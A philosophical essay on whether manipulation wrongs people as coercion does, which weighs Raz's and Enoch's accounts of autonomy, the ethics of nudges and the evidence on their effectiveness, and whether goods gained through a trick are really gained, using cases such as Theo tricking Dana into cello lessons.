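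Burra instead questions how much the idea of a subjected will explains. A boss may say "come to work on time or I'll fire you", but not "sleep with me or I'll fire you". The penalty is the same, and in both cases the boss bends the employee to his will. Burra thinks the difference lies in what an employer's power is for, which has little to do with freedom. Wall similarly says that a person who threatens to hurt you unless you stop assaulting a stranger is enforcing morality rather than trying to subject you to his will. So Raz seems to need a prior account of which threats are wrongful, and presumably of which influences are too.

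Burra makes a similar point about fraud. Suppose an art dealer sells a client a fake Vermeer at the price of a real one. If the dealer lied and the client took proper care, the client should get his money back. If the dealer made an innocent mistake and the client ignored independent advice that the painting was a fake, it is less clear who should bear the loss. The client has the same false belief in both cases. Raz can reply that independence concerns how the client came to believe it. But Burra asks why that should matter to a theory of *autonomy*, and suspects that the duty not to defraud people would exist even in a morality where being the author of one's life had no weight.

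This is a good objection to using autonomy to explain everything that is wrong with force and fraud, but a weaker objection to comparing the two. Whatever the right explanation is, deception can invalidate a contract, just as the threat of force can.

### Giving up force without taking up trickery

Suppose a city council rightly believes that live music enriches people's lives. It would never fine anyone for staying at home, so it publishes an invented study in which concertgoers live nine years longer, perhaps thinking this is the liberal thing to do. On Raz's view, publishing the study violates citizens' independence, as fines would, and the real value of music justifies it no more than it would justify fines.

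Colburn (2012), in *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism*, explains that Raz adopts a version of Mill's harm principle. A government may not coerce people merely to keep them from bad options, but it may make them fulfil their duty to help provide others with good ones. If the same conditions apply to manipulation, a council may tax its citizens to build a concert hall but may not trick them into attending concerts.

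Burra notes that Raz accepts paternalistic coercion that reduces someone's options when this serves her own autonomy. The same exception would presumably cover a trick that kept someone out of a cult that would wreck her ability to think for herself. It would not obviously cover Theo, because Dana can be the author of her life without a cello.

Most of what a perfectionist government might want to do, such as subsidising tickets, teaching music in schools and arguing its case, involves neither force nor tricks. Jonathan Quong thinks that Raz is not entitled to endorse even the subsidies, which Quong groups with "other means of manipulating citizens into making good choices" (quoted by Colburn). He argues that if autonomy is demanding enough to rule out all coercion for people's own good, it will probably rule out these gentler methods as well. If it is undemanding enough to allow them, it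 cannot support a general rule against coercion.

The dilemma is less threatening if subsidies are not manipulative, and they do not seem to be. A half-price ticket is cheaper, which gives people a real reason to go, and they can weigh that reason as they weigh any other price. Quong could correctly reply that the government is still trying to steer them, but a friend who offers to drive Dana to her lesson is steering her too, and she is no less able to think about whether to accept. Advertising is harder to judge as a class, since an honest poster and the invented study are both advertising. Raz can allow the poster and condemn the study without changing his position.

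### Tricking someone out of a worthless pursuit

A more serious difficulty comes from Raz's own account of why autonomy matters. He writes that "autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good" and holds that the ideal of autonomy requires only that morally acceptable options be available. This helps him explain why some freedoms matter more than others. A ban on cruelty to animals, for example, removes no option that makes anyone's autonomy valuable.

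Wall discusses Raz's example of a man who counts pebbles on a beach because he wrongly believes there is something good about it. Suppose his daughter tells him, falsely, that the council has closed the beach, and he takes up birdwatching instead. If his autonomy had no value while he was counting pebbles, it is not clear what he lost because of her lie.

Dana's position is different because whatever she does with her evenings instead of playing is probably worth something. Raz needs a special explanation to object to the daughter's lie, but not to object to Theo's.

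Raz has a practical argument against coercing people out of bad pursuits. In Quong's reconstruction, which Colburn reports, the state cannot force people away from bad options without also interfering with their autonomous pursuit of good ones. Prison, for example, takes away nearly all of a person's options at once, whereas the daughter's lie closes off a single beach. Quong objects that Raz's argument would fail against coercion that was aimed precisely enough, and manipulation can often be aimed more precisely than any law. If this were Raz's whole case against coercion, the case against manipulation would be weaker than the case against coercion.

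Raz could appeal to independence instead. In *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025), David Enoch argues that Raz's account of autonomy is deeply relational, perhaps more so than others have appreciated. On a relational reading, the way the daughter deals with her father is wrong however he was spending his mornings. Quong would not accept this, since he thinks that blocking an option need not be disrespectful if one is confident that it is bad. That seems too hasty when the option is blocked by lying, because she can be right that counting pebbles is worthless and still be treating her father like a toddler. The main problem with appealing to independence is that it is supposed to matter as a condition of autonomy. If autonomy is worth nothing while he is counting pebbles, it is odd for independence to keep its full value.

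Raz's concern with whole lives helps here. The pebbles take up only some of the father's mornings, and his daughter's interference may also affect his marriage, his trade and now his birdwatching. Wall suggests that when someone closes off an option by an unjustified threat, this casts a "shadow" over the options that remain. The effect is small if the threat comes from a passing stranger, but it can be large if it comes from a spouse or an employer. If lies have the same effect, a lie that ends a worthless activity can still spoil a good one. This is most convincing if the father finds out and starts to wonder what else his daughter has arranged. If he never finds out, a believer in objective goods can still say that birdwatching is worse for him in a way he will never notice, but the effect is then small.

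Colburn offers Raz more help by adding responsibility to his account of autonomy. If a person's life goes just as she thinks it should because of "benevolent external management", that does not make it autonomous. She must also be responsible for its going that way. For Colburn, this means that her life depends on her own free and intentional actions, and that it is appropriate to hold her to account for it, for instance by praising or blaming her. He argues that successful coercion always reduces a person's responsibility, and so damages her autonomy even when it only blocks something bad.

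His argument is about coercion, but much of it carries over. The father still bought the binoculars and learned the birds himself. But he didn't see through pebble counting and give it up, so he can't take credit for that. Wall observes that deliberately rejecting a bad option for a good one may itself make someone more autonomous, and the daughter's lie took that chance away. This is probably Raz's best answer, because it identifies a loss without claiming that counting pebbles had any value.

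It does not make the loss large. Wall adds that people always have plenty of opportunities to choose badly, and that extra worthless options generally do not help someone who already has many valuable ones. If the father would have gone on counting until he died, his daughter deprived him of an opportunity he was never going to take, and he got the birds in exchange. A Razian could insist that this is still a violation, but it would be difficult to argue that it was as serious as tricking him out of his marriage.

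One could instead drop the premise that causes the problem. Enoch concludes in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* that two of Raz's claims are "too strong": that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good, and that bad options make no difference to its value. Wall takes a case from Bernard Williams that points the same way, in which the painter Paul Gauguin abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is immoral, but Wall thinks Gauguin has a real interest in having the option because his life is built around his art. It does not follow that he has a *claim* to the option, since nobody has a claim to treat others wrongly.

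Suppose Gauguin's wife had kept him in France by pretending to be ill. She would have prevented a wrong against herself and their children, and he could hardly have complained that she had denied him the chance to commit it, but he would still have lost a great deal. If Wall is right, a person tricked out of a bad option can lose something of value even when the trick is justified. Accepting this would make it easier for Raz to explain what people lose when they are manipulated, but harder for him to claim that a government takes nothing of value from people when it closes off their bad options.

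### Flattery, knives and false warnings

If Theo flatters Dana into booking one lesson, he does something much less serious than a mugger who holds a knife to her throat. Raz can accept this, since shoplifting and bank robbery both violate property rights and nobody concludes that they deserve the same sentence. Enoch emphasises in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* that autonomy comes in degrees, both for single decisions and for whole lives. The parity claim is therefore plausible if it means that coercion and manipulation involve the same kind of wrong, but plainly false if it means that any act of manipulation is as bad as any act of coercion.

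Comparing the flatterer with the mugger is also unfair, because the flatterer is about as mild as manipulators get and the mugger is close to the worst sort of coercer. We could as easily pick a pair that makes manipulation look worse. Philosophers who write about free will imagine cases in which someone reprogrammes all or most of a person's mental states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation. They typically think that the victim loses her free will. Beth's dean, who had her brainwashed into loving work, did something of this sort. A stranger who threatens to scratch your car if you park in a certain spot, on the other hand, coerces you only mildly. Most people would rather give up the parking spot than be brainwashed as Beth was.

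A fairer test keeps the stakes the same. Wall uses the parking spot to compare threats with warnings. A stranger tells you that your car will probably get damaged there, either as a threat or to warn you about construction work overhead. Wall suggests that we always have some reason to resist an unjustified threat. We have no such reason to resist a warning given in good faith.

But suppose the stranger wants the spot for himself and has invented the construction work. You will give his lie as much weight as an honest warning. You have a reason to resist him, but you don't know about it, so it can't influence what you do. In this respect the liar has more control over you than the bully would have had.

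A person who gives in to a threat can also keep her own opinion. The pianist who obeys to save his fingers may still think the demand is outrageous, and once the danger has passed he can do as he likes again. Manipulation, by contrast, can keep affecting someone after the manipulator is gone. A woman whose mother convinced her at fifteen that she was too delicate to travel may still turn down trips at fifty and give her own reasons for it.

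This advantage of coercion does not always hold. Constant fear can take over a person's thinking, as it does with the Hounded Woman, while a guilt trip that Dana sees through may leave her judgement largely intact. Coercion also tends to be harder to escape. One phone call to the teacher would expose Theo's lie, but learning more about the mugger would not remove the threat of the knife.

How seriously manipulation violates autonomy also depends on how often it occurs. Enoch imagines someone who knows that his partner is more accommodating after a good meal, so he waits until after dinner to bring up their holiday plans. We can suppose that she will enjoy the holiday he has in mind more than the one she would have chosen. Done once, this is a minor failure to respect her autonomy. Enoch then asks us to picture a relationship in which almost every interaction is like this. She might never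 face a threat or make a bad decision, and still have rather little say in her own life. Enoch thinks it is hard to explain how manipulation offends against autonomy at all, though he offers an explanation, so we should not expect a precise way to weigh repeated manipulation against coercion.

Whether Theo's lie is worse than a threat to end the friendship depends on how badly Dana needs him as a friend, which he ignores when he says "at least I didn't force her." If she could not do without his friendship, the threat could well be crueller than the lie. If she could, she might reasonably prefer the threat, because she could refuse and would know exactly what sort of friend he had been, while the lie gives her nothing to refuse.

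## Can manipulation support a person's autonomy?

Theo's lie sends Dana somewhere she had not chosen to go, but some manipulators help people carry out what they have already decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Suppose he falsely tells her that her ex has already moved another woman in. She stays away, as she had decided to do when she was thinking clearly.

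If manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, perhaps Irving does nothing wrong, since his lie supports the most important decision Tonya has made in years. But most of us would want him to try something honest first, such as reading her the message she sent him on the night she left, and he would have no moral reason to prefer that if the lie were entirely innocent.

One could say instead that the lie reduces Tonya's autonomy briefly but increases it over her life. That explains why the message would be better while still excusing Irving. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to reduce a person's autonomy now to increase it later will not accept this view. It may also excuse too much. A teacher might manipulate a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at reflecting on her own life. The student may gain as much autonomy as Tonya does, but she never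 decided to take the class, and adding up gains and losses leaves out that difference.

A third verdict is that Irving was wrong to lie despite the gain. People may hold this view if they reject trading autonomy now for autonomy later. Others may think he was right to lie, but that the reasons against lying have little to do with autonomy.

Each verdict depends on the assumption that Tonya's decision to leave is the one that counts. That is usually safe when the partner is abusive, but wavering can also be the start of a change of mind. If her partner had been sober for two years and she had thought for months about going back, returning might be as much her own decision as leaving was. Irving would then be overruling her while believing that he was supporting her.

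### Does a deceived person still choose?

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that when we have a duty not to manipulate or deceive each other, it has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, set out her main argument about deception roughly as follows:

1. A person acts autonomously if she makes the choice that she sees as justified in the circumstances.
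2. Deception does not prevent her from making that choice.
3. So deception does not undermine her autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

This fits Dana's case quite well, since Theo's lie leaves her to decide whether to play. Taylor similarly argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a patient's autonomy with respect to her decisions.

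Martin and Strudler reject the first premise. They imagine that scientists kidnap you, put your brain in a vat and feed it experiences of ordinary life. Every morning you seem to choose pancakes, though there are no pancakes. They do not think this choice is autonomous, however wholehearted it is. The kidnapping makes little difference, since someone who fell into the vat by accident would have much the same problem. They conclude that the deeper a person's error about the facts, the less her choice expresses her own preferences. They make exceptions for errors that are her own fault and for reasonable gambles, like that of Columbus, who was wrong about reaching India but knew that he might be.

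The vat example may be convincing only because the vat takes away nearly everything, whereas Dana has one false belief. Martin and Strudler have another argument that covers smaller lies. In Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and plans, then abandons her. Because she has come to trust him, she accepts what he tells her without checking it, and so leaves part of her decision to him. He compromises her autonomy by betraying that trust.

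Tonya's case shows why the argument from trust is needed. Her false belief brings her choice closer to her settled preferences, so the principle about error doesn't explain what is wrong with Irving's lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another reply to Buss, that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the ends they have autonomously chosen. But this lie makes Tonya more able to achieve hers. Still, she relied on Irving to tell her how things were, and he used that reliance to steer her, even if it was toward what she had wanted.

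Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation. She argues that much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is courtship, which may hardly be possible without manipulation, since few people would want a suitor to list his faults on the first evening. Greenspan similarly argues that autonomy is less central in close relationships than elsewhere, though it still limits what people may do to each other. A defender of autonomy can reply to Buss that if autonomous people would consent to a kind of manipulation, that kind is not wrongful.

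That answer needs a way to tell the kinds apart, and Martin and Strudler propose one. In their example, a soldier coming home from Iraq wants to surprise her husband, so she asks his friend to get him to the airport, and the friend makes up a reason for needing his help there. Martin and Strudler hold that deceiving someone does not violate his autonomy if the deceiver reasonably sees himself as acting for the other person's sake, he is not correcting some defect in that person, and the good they will share essentially depends on deception. The surprise meets the last condition because the husband cannot know about it in advance.

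Irving fails this test because he is making up for Tonya's weakness and because a person can stay away from an abuser without being lied to. Theo also fails, because a person can play the cello while knowing the truth. The test permits little benevolent manipulation beyond surprises and some kinds of romance.

### Having the final say and living by one's commitments

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over what happens, and non-alienation is shaping one's life according to one's own deep commitments. With this distinction, we can say that Tonya gains some autonomy from Irving's interference but still misses out on some.

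In his example, he is committed to a diet for the sake of his health and the people he loves, but he eats a dessert anyway. Nobody forces him, so he is sovereign, but for the moment his life departs from what he cares about most. If his son takes the dessert away while he protests, his life fits his commitments better, but he no longer has the final say.

A nudge can leave a person both sovereign and living by their own commitments. Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher but has trouble resisting bacon, and that the owner of his cafeteria deliberately keeps it away from eye level. He remains sovereign because he can still take the bacon without penalty, and he lives by his commitments because he doesn't take it. Enoch still thinks the owner has not treated him as autonomous people ideally treat each other.

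He explains what is missing with an idea from the theory of knowledge. A skilled archer can shoot well and still hit the bullseye by a fluke, so that her skill does not explain her success. The same can happen with beliefs. If you glance at a stopped clock when it happens to be right, and have no reason to doubt it, your belief about the time is true and well founded. Most philosophers would still say that you did not know the time, because you were right only by luck. On one popular account, knowledge requires reaching the truth because one has thought well.

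Enoch thinks autonomy has the same structure. In a fully autonomous choice, a person acts on her commitments (non-alienation) because the choice was hers (sovereignty). If a man who keeps kosher sees the bacon, wants it and leaves it, we can explain this by his commitment and the fact that the choice was up to him. If the owner has put the bacon where he is unlikely to look, that explanation leaves out the owner's important role. The man still has both sovereignty and non-alienation, but his sovereignty does not explain his non-alienation.

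Enoch allows that other things may have helped cause the choice. A kind word from a colleague that morning might have helped the man resist the bacon without reducing his autonomy. The factors that matter are those that belong in a good explanation of the choice, and which ones do depends on the context. Enoch can therefore say that a deliberate nudge damages autonomy more than an accidental arrangement with the same effect, because we would rarely mention the accident when explaining why the man skipped the bacon.

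This is also the shakiest part of the account. What stands out in an explanation depends on who is asking, but it would be strange if a diner became less autonomous because a behavioural scientist was studying his choice of lunch. Enoch suspects that only contexts relevant to the person and his autonomy should count, but he is not sure how to tell which those are.

Because autonomy comes in degrees, Enoch need not worry about mixed cases. An employer who gives her staff sound reasons to save, but uses a deep voice because she thinks people trust deep voices, is partly persuading and partly nudging them. Enoch also finds a small shortfall in autonomy, though not necessarily a wrong, when someone keeps chocolate at the department office instead of in his own room. Having it within reach and eating it in moderation would be a fuller achievement.

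Awkwardly, this implies that the owner could give his kosher customer a greater achievement by putting the bacon directly in front of him. Enoch replies that autonomy is often a by-product of pursuing other things and is a poor goal to aim at. Even if people's autonomy gave us some reason to tempt them, other reasons could outweigh it.

### What Irving's help takes away

Tonya keeps the final say, since she could go back tonight, and she acts on her commitment. But we cannot properly explain why she stayed away without mentioning Irving's story. She is also misled about what she would be going back to, which Enoch counts as compromising autonomy by itself. She is therefore less autonomous than if she had kept to her decision by herself, but probably more autonomous than if she had gone back, since she would then have abandoned her commitment and returned to a man who controlled her.

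So manipulation can support a person's autonomy, but only as second best. Enoch describes nudging as breaking the connection between sovereignty and non-alienation, which fits some cases better than others. If Tonya would have gone back without the lie, there was no connection for Irving to break. If she would have stayed away without it, he took from her the achievement of doing so on her own and gave her nothing in return. The lie harms her most when she doesn't need it, and Irving can rarely be sure whether she needs it.

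The account also distinguishes Tonya's case from Dana's. If Dana has been promising herself for a year that she will play again, Theo's lie at least brings her life into line with one of her commitments. If she is content without music, it doesn't, however good the cello is for her. Enoch treats the real value of what someone chooses as a separate question. He is inclined to think that people can make bad choices autonomously, and suggests that the greatest practical achievement may be to reach, through one's own control, something good that fits one's commitments. Theo's lie can't give Dana that achievement, even if it leads her to something good, because she wouldn't have reached it through her own control.

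This doesn't settle whether Irving acts wrongly, and Enoch deliberately leaves that question open. He suggests that a nudge is pro tanto wrong when the relationship between the two people includes a duty not to upset autonomy in that way and to that extent, though other considerations can outweigh the duty. Someone who suggests a holiday to his partner owes it to her not to bypass her reasoning entirely, but he may smile when he asks. Governments may owe citizens something different. It seems sensible to leave the question there, but it means we need to know what friends owe each other before we can judge Irving, and theories of autonomy don't tell us that.

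### Savings plans and salads

The most practical test is a nudge toward a benefit people already want. Many employees who would like to save more for retirement never fill in the form, and many diners who take the chips agree that the salad would be better for them. Automatic enrolment and a salad at eye level help them do what they say they want. Enoch would still ask why a particular employee saved as much as she did, and the answer would have to mention the default.

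Moles (2015), in *Nudging for Liberals*, thinks nudges differ too much to be judged all together. Some are manipulative because they make people think worse. A label warning that potatoes contain L-ascorbic acid might put shoppers off by making vitamin C sound like a dangerous chemical. Other nudges, such as printing the sugar and fat content of packaged food in bold, help people think better.

Defaults and salads placed at eye level take advantage of habits people already have, which Moles calls "cognitive opportunism". He compares this to a salesman who takes advantage of a customer's exhaustion to sell her something. The salesman didn't tire her out, but he has still done something objectionable. Moles nevertheless thinks that opportunistic and even manipulative nudges can be permissible if they serve legitimate goals and people can resist them almost effortlessly, because what people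 do will then reflect their own will.

That last step needs more support, because a person may fail to resist even an easily resistible influence if she hasn't noticed it. For example, an employee can opt out of a savings plan by ticking a box, but if she never opened the letter, her saving reflects her inattention at least as much as her will.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, gives a better defence by arguing that people can reason well while responding to a nudge. He thinks nudges work by triggering simple rules that people already use, such as taking the first option that is good enough, or doing nothing if they cannot make an informed choice. These rules ignore a lot of information, but nobody has time to compare every option when choosing a sandwich, and keeping a default is wise when an expert chose it as a recommendation.

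Parmer says this counts as good reasoning only if the rule suits the situation, draws on the person's own view of what matters, and can be dropped when she sees reason to. For example, an employee who suspects that the company's "Wellness Guru" is really there to cut costs should be able to ignore the fruit at the entrance and look at everything on offer. Parmer knew of no direct tests of whether people's doubts interrupt a nudge in this way.

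He then gives a case that complicates his defence. A grocer puts his most profitable snacks by the door and better ones, at similar prices, by the tills. His customers sensibly take the first snack that is good enough. The grocer manipulates them by relying on their good reasoning.

Suppose the grocer swaps the displays so that the better snacks come first. His customers use the same rule, and he predicts their behaviour just as accurately, but they end up with what they have most reason to buy. Far fewer people would object. So with nudges of this kind, the value of the end seems to weaken the complaint. The customers already want a good snack, which makes the layout easier to defend than if he were using it to give them a taste for lentils.

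### How strong are nudges?

For some years, published research suggested that nudges were fairly powerful. Mertens and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than 200 studies found an average effect of d = 0.43, meaning that people who received a nudge differed from those who did not by 0.43 standard deviations on average. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, quotes a comparison of this effect with a treatment that raises IQ by six and a half points.

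But researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study if it finds an effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with models that correct for this. The average effect fell to 0.04, or a little over half a point on the IQ comparison. It was 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from any study that reported several.

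| Nudges | Uncorrected effect (d) | Corrected | Corrected, most precise estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rearranging the options | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assisting with decisions | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Food choices | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Financial choices | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The corrected figures are uncertain. For rearranging the options, plausible values range from zero to 0.43, or to 0.49 on the most precise estimates. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied from nudge to nudge in every group except financial choices, so some nudges may work even where the average one does not. In *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, Bakdash and Marusich (2022) similarly concluded from the same data that nudges work in a limited range of cases but not in general.

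Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of unpublished results in another way. As Dung reports, they obtained all 126 trials that two large American "nudge units" had run and compared them with trials in academic journals. Nudges changed behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 in the nudge units' trials. The journal trials were much smaller, with about 480 participants on average against about 10,000, so they could reliably detect only large effects, and those were the ones that got published.

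Defaults may be among the stronger nudges. A 2023 meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimated their average effect at d = 0.58, compared with 0.43 for making an option more accessible. The estimate for defaults comes from only 14 results and is compatible with values from 0.17 to 1.00. Moles describes the rise in retirement saving under automatic enrolment as dramatic. This fits poorly with an average effect of zero for financial nudges, so the average for a whole field is evidently a poor guide to its most famous example.

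Enoch thinks that the more powerful a nudge is, the more it reduces people's autonomy. This is plausible for a policy as a whole but can mislead us about individuals. An average effect of 1.4 percentage points means that about 14 more people in every thousand do what the designer hoped. Those 14 owe their choice to the nudge just as much as if it had changed everyone's choice. It may not have affected the others' choices, but Enoch points out in a note that people who would have chosen well anyway may no longer be able to know that they did so without help.

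Dung reaches a conclusion less comforting for policymakers, that a weak nudge has smaller benefits but does not face proportionally weaker moral objections. If it is objectionable for a government to influence its citizens without telling them, it is about as objectionable when it sways 14 people in a thousand as when it sways 87.

### Telling people about the nudge

According to the review *Nudgeability*, people commonly believe that nudges work only on those who are unaware of them. If that were true, a designer would have to choose between honesty and results. The review adds that many people do fail to notice a nudge unless someone points it out. The worry is that once they know about it, they will feel pushed around and do the opposite.

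Experiments give this worry little support. In a 2019 field experiment, *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, researchers used three nudges at a take-away food outlet, one of which moved healthier products to a more prominent place. They then added a message saying that the aim was to help customers make healthy choices. Fresh fruit sales were comparable in the week with the message and the week with the nudges alone, and customers did not buy more unhealthy food in response to the message. However, the message did not mention that anyone had moved the products, so customers learned the purpose of the nudge but not how it worked.

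Nudges can be explained more fully. Participants in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* read that one option had been ticked in advance to make them more likely to choose it, and that people are usually unaware of the technique. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) report that disclosure volunteered in advance increased compliance with online defaults. *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, a 2023 study of a pre-packed basket of climate-friendly groceries, found that people accepted the default more readily when they were told about it. It also reviews earlier work and reports that open nudges are often about as effective as hidden ones, though this depends on the context.

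Part of the reason may be that a designer who explains a default seems more trustworthy, which gives people a better reason to keep it. Their decision then depends more on their own judgement, so on Enoch's account they are closer to being fully autonomous, though not all the way there.

Such results mean that employers and cafeteria managers can often get what they want without hiding anything. They help Theo with the cancellable lessons but not with the lie. Irving's story about the other woman would also stop working as soon as he explained it. But he could tell Tonya that he has booked dinner for the two of them every night this week because she is most tempted to ring her ex in the evenings, and she might well be grateful.

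## Does a manipulated person still gain the good?

Theo defends his lie by weighing it against the thirty good years of music that Dana had as a result. He assumes that the lie got her something worth having, but some goods depend on how a person came by them. Someone who steals a medal, for example, has the object but hasn't won anything. If music is like that, the lie could spoil what Theo meant to give Dana, leaving him little or nothing to weigh against it.

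### What a trick can deliver

A person who is tricked into saving money still gets the full financial benefit. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, cites a retirement plan in which the share of employees saving rose from 49 to 86 per cent when the employer began enrolling them automatically. An employee who never read the letter about the plan will draw the same pension as a colleague who read it and made the same contributions. Similarly, if a woman manipulates her husband into giving up cigarettes, his lungs recover just as they would have if he had quit after studying the statistics.

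Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, contrasts medical treatment with learning to care about music. A patient can leave her cure to her doctor because she doesn't need to know how to cure herself. Someone learning to care about music can't leave the caring to her teacher, because the understanding she lacks is what she is after. Other people can supply us with health and money, sometimes without our knowledge, but they can only help us towards an understanding of music.

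Skill and achievement fall in between. Theo's lie can get Dana to a lesson, but if she plays well after two years, that is because she practised, and why she started hardly matters. Nobody thinks less of a swimmer's Olympic medal because her parents first sent her to the pool to get her out of the house. But a prize wouldn't be Dana's achievement if Theo bribed the jury to give it to her. A trick can also take away an achievement that lies in the choice itself, like resisting the bacon in Enoch's cafeteria.

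Whether someone manipulated into a friendship gains a real one depends less on how it began than on what keeps it going now. Suppose Theo tells Dana, falsely, that a shy colleague called Ruth once spoke up to save Dana's job, and Dana invites Ruth to lunch out of gratitude. If gratitude is all that keeps the lunches going, Dana is fond of Ruth only for something she never did. But after a year they may laugh at the same things and know each other's troubles, and then the friendship is as real as most.

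Convictions work in much the same way. Lichtenberg taught students the arguments for and against the death penalty, and she rarely felt that this changed their minds. Then a lawyer visited and simply told them about a condemned man he had represented. Many of them rushed up afterwards to ask how they could do such work. She found this somewhat depressing, and notes that a full treatment would also have to consider murder victims and their families. Still, the students had learned something true and relevant, and they could then test their new conviction against the arguments. If the lawyer had invented the man, a student whose view depended on the story would have held an unsupported view, even if it happened to be correct.

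Appreciating art is perhaps the most demanding case. A man who listens to Schubert only because he believes it will raise his IQ hears all the notes, but he doesn't appreciate the music yet because his interest is in the benefit he expects from it. He is still in a good position to start appreciating it.

| Good | Can a trick start it? | Can it go on depending on the trick? |
|---|---|---|
| Health, savings | Yes | Yes |
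| Skill, achievement | Yes, if the person does the work | Mostly, unless the achievement lies in the choice itself |
| Friendship | Yes | No |
| Conviction | Yes | Only as a belief without real support |
| Appreciation of art | Yes | No |

### Dana at the cello

Playing the cello offers several of these goods, so Theo's methods can spoil some without affecting others. In (a) he gives Dana his reasons, and if they persuade her, she plays because she thinks it will enrich her life. Nothing she later finds in the music undermines her reason for starting, and she can take credit for the decision.

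In (b) she practises for the sake of her teacher, who she believes is dying. Her playing improves just as fast, possibly faster. What else she gains depends on whether she comes to care about the music itself. If by spring she is working on a Bach suite because she wants to hear it sound right, the lie no longer motivates her, and she would probably keep playing if she found out. If she still plays only for her teacher, she has gained some skill but little appreciation, and she may well stop when she learns that her teacher is fine.

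Either way, the manipulation still spoils some things. Suppose Dana records a piece and sends it to her teacher as a farewell. The teacher is in excellent health, so the recording will puzzle her. However much Dana comes to love the cello, the recording will never be the farewell she intended.

The guilt in (c) is likely to do more damage because it is tied to the playing itself. Dana would practice because she wrongly feels she owes it, and she could play well for years without enjoying it. Fletcher's list of objective goods includes happiness and self-respect as well as achievement, so Theo would be giving her one of these while reducing others. If the listed goods benefit only people who enjoy or want them, he might not be benefiting her at all.

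### Does she have to think it is good?

Two liberal political philosophers, Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka, defend a principle called the endorsement constraint, under which Theo could fail completely. Kymlicka holds that other people can't improve someone's life by running it on values that she doesn't accept herself. He concludes that a government defeats its own purpose if it tries to improve people's lives by bypassing or overriding their beliefs about value. Dworkin, quoted in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček, 2021), similarly denies that his life can be better for him because of "some feature or component I think has no value".

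Thomas Hurka, a perfectionist critic of Kymlicka, distinguishes two versions of the idea:

- **Strong version:** an activity adds nothing to a person's life unless she believes it is valuable.
- **Weak version:** a valuable activity adds more to her life if she believes it is valuable, but it can add something even if she doesn't.

Suppose playing the cello is worth 10 to Dana if she endorses it, and the quiet evenings she now endorses are worth 3. Theo gets her to play instead, but she never sees the point of it. On the strong version, the cello is then worth 0, so she is worse off by 3. On the weak version, it might be worth 6, so she is better off by 3. This is why Hurka says that only the strong version supports keeping the state neutral about what is good.

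He adds that endorsement can't create value where there is none, so Raz's pebble counter would gain nothing from believing that counting pebbles is worthwhile. Sládeček replies that people get pleasure from worthless pastimes and would lose it if someone stopped them. That seems right, so Theo should count whatever pleasure Dana took in her evenings as a loss.

Hurka objects to the strong version by pointing to Kafka and Wittgenstein, who withheld some of their extraordinary writing because they were dissatisfied with it. A defender could reply that this shows only that the books are good, not that writing them was good for Kafka. But if achievement makes a life better, it is hard to believe that Kafka's life contained none.

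In a plainer counterexample, a man who thinks tetanus injections are useless is still better off if a doctor gives him one while he is unconscious and it keeps him from getting tetanus. The defender can reply that the man does endorse not having tetanus. On that reply, the constraint applies only to people's ends, and it doesn't rule out tricking them into things that serve ends they already have, such as staying healthy or having enough money in old age.

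Dworkin's case for the constraint draws on Aristotle's idea that living well is a skilful response to one's circumstances. He doubts that a life goes better when it has been "narrowed, simplified and bowdlerized by others in advance". This is a good reason to think that Dana loses something when Theo arranges her evenings, but it doesn't show that she gains nothing.

In a note, Lichtenberg cites another argument, L. W. Sumner's worry that it would be strange if someone's life could go well when she had no positive attitude towards it. This is plausible about a whole life but much less so about each part of one. A novelist can be delighted with her life and still think the Latin she learned at school was a waste of time, even though it improved every book she wrote.

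It is also unclear what endorsement requires. Sládeček observes that adults can think Shakespeare well worth studying without wanting to spend their own time on him. Dana might likewise think the cello worth playing, but for somebody else. Richard Arneson, another critic of Dworkin, argues that the constraint does not protect people whose endorsement is this weak, because others could push them quite hard towards things they value but haven't made their own aims. Sládeček answers that a man who ranks achievement above drinking beer on the sofa hasn't agreed to let anyone force him off it. That is true, but it concerns what others may do to him, and the constraint was meant to settle whether he would benefit.

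The weak version is more believable, and it allows that Theo may have done Dana some good. A further problem with the strong version is that manipulation can satisfy it rather easily. If a council fines people for missing concerts, they may attend and resent the music, whereas if it tricks them with an invented study, they may come to think concerts are wonderful. Anyone who wants the constraint to rule out the invented study therefore has to say which endorsements count.

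### If Dana is glad afterwards

Suppose Dana, at seventy, says that going back to the cello was the best thing she ever did. Theo may feel vindicated, and some philosophers offer him support. Arneson points out that paternalistic coercion may push a person into a way of life that she comes to affirm as best for her, when she would otherwise have drifted from one goal to another. Hurka imagines that he wants to read philosophy but can't resist the television, so his wife forces or tricks him into reading. In time, he may acquire the right motive through habit.

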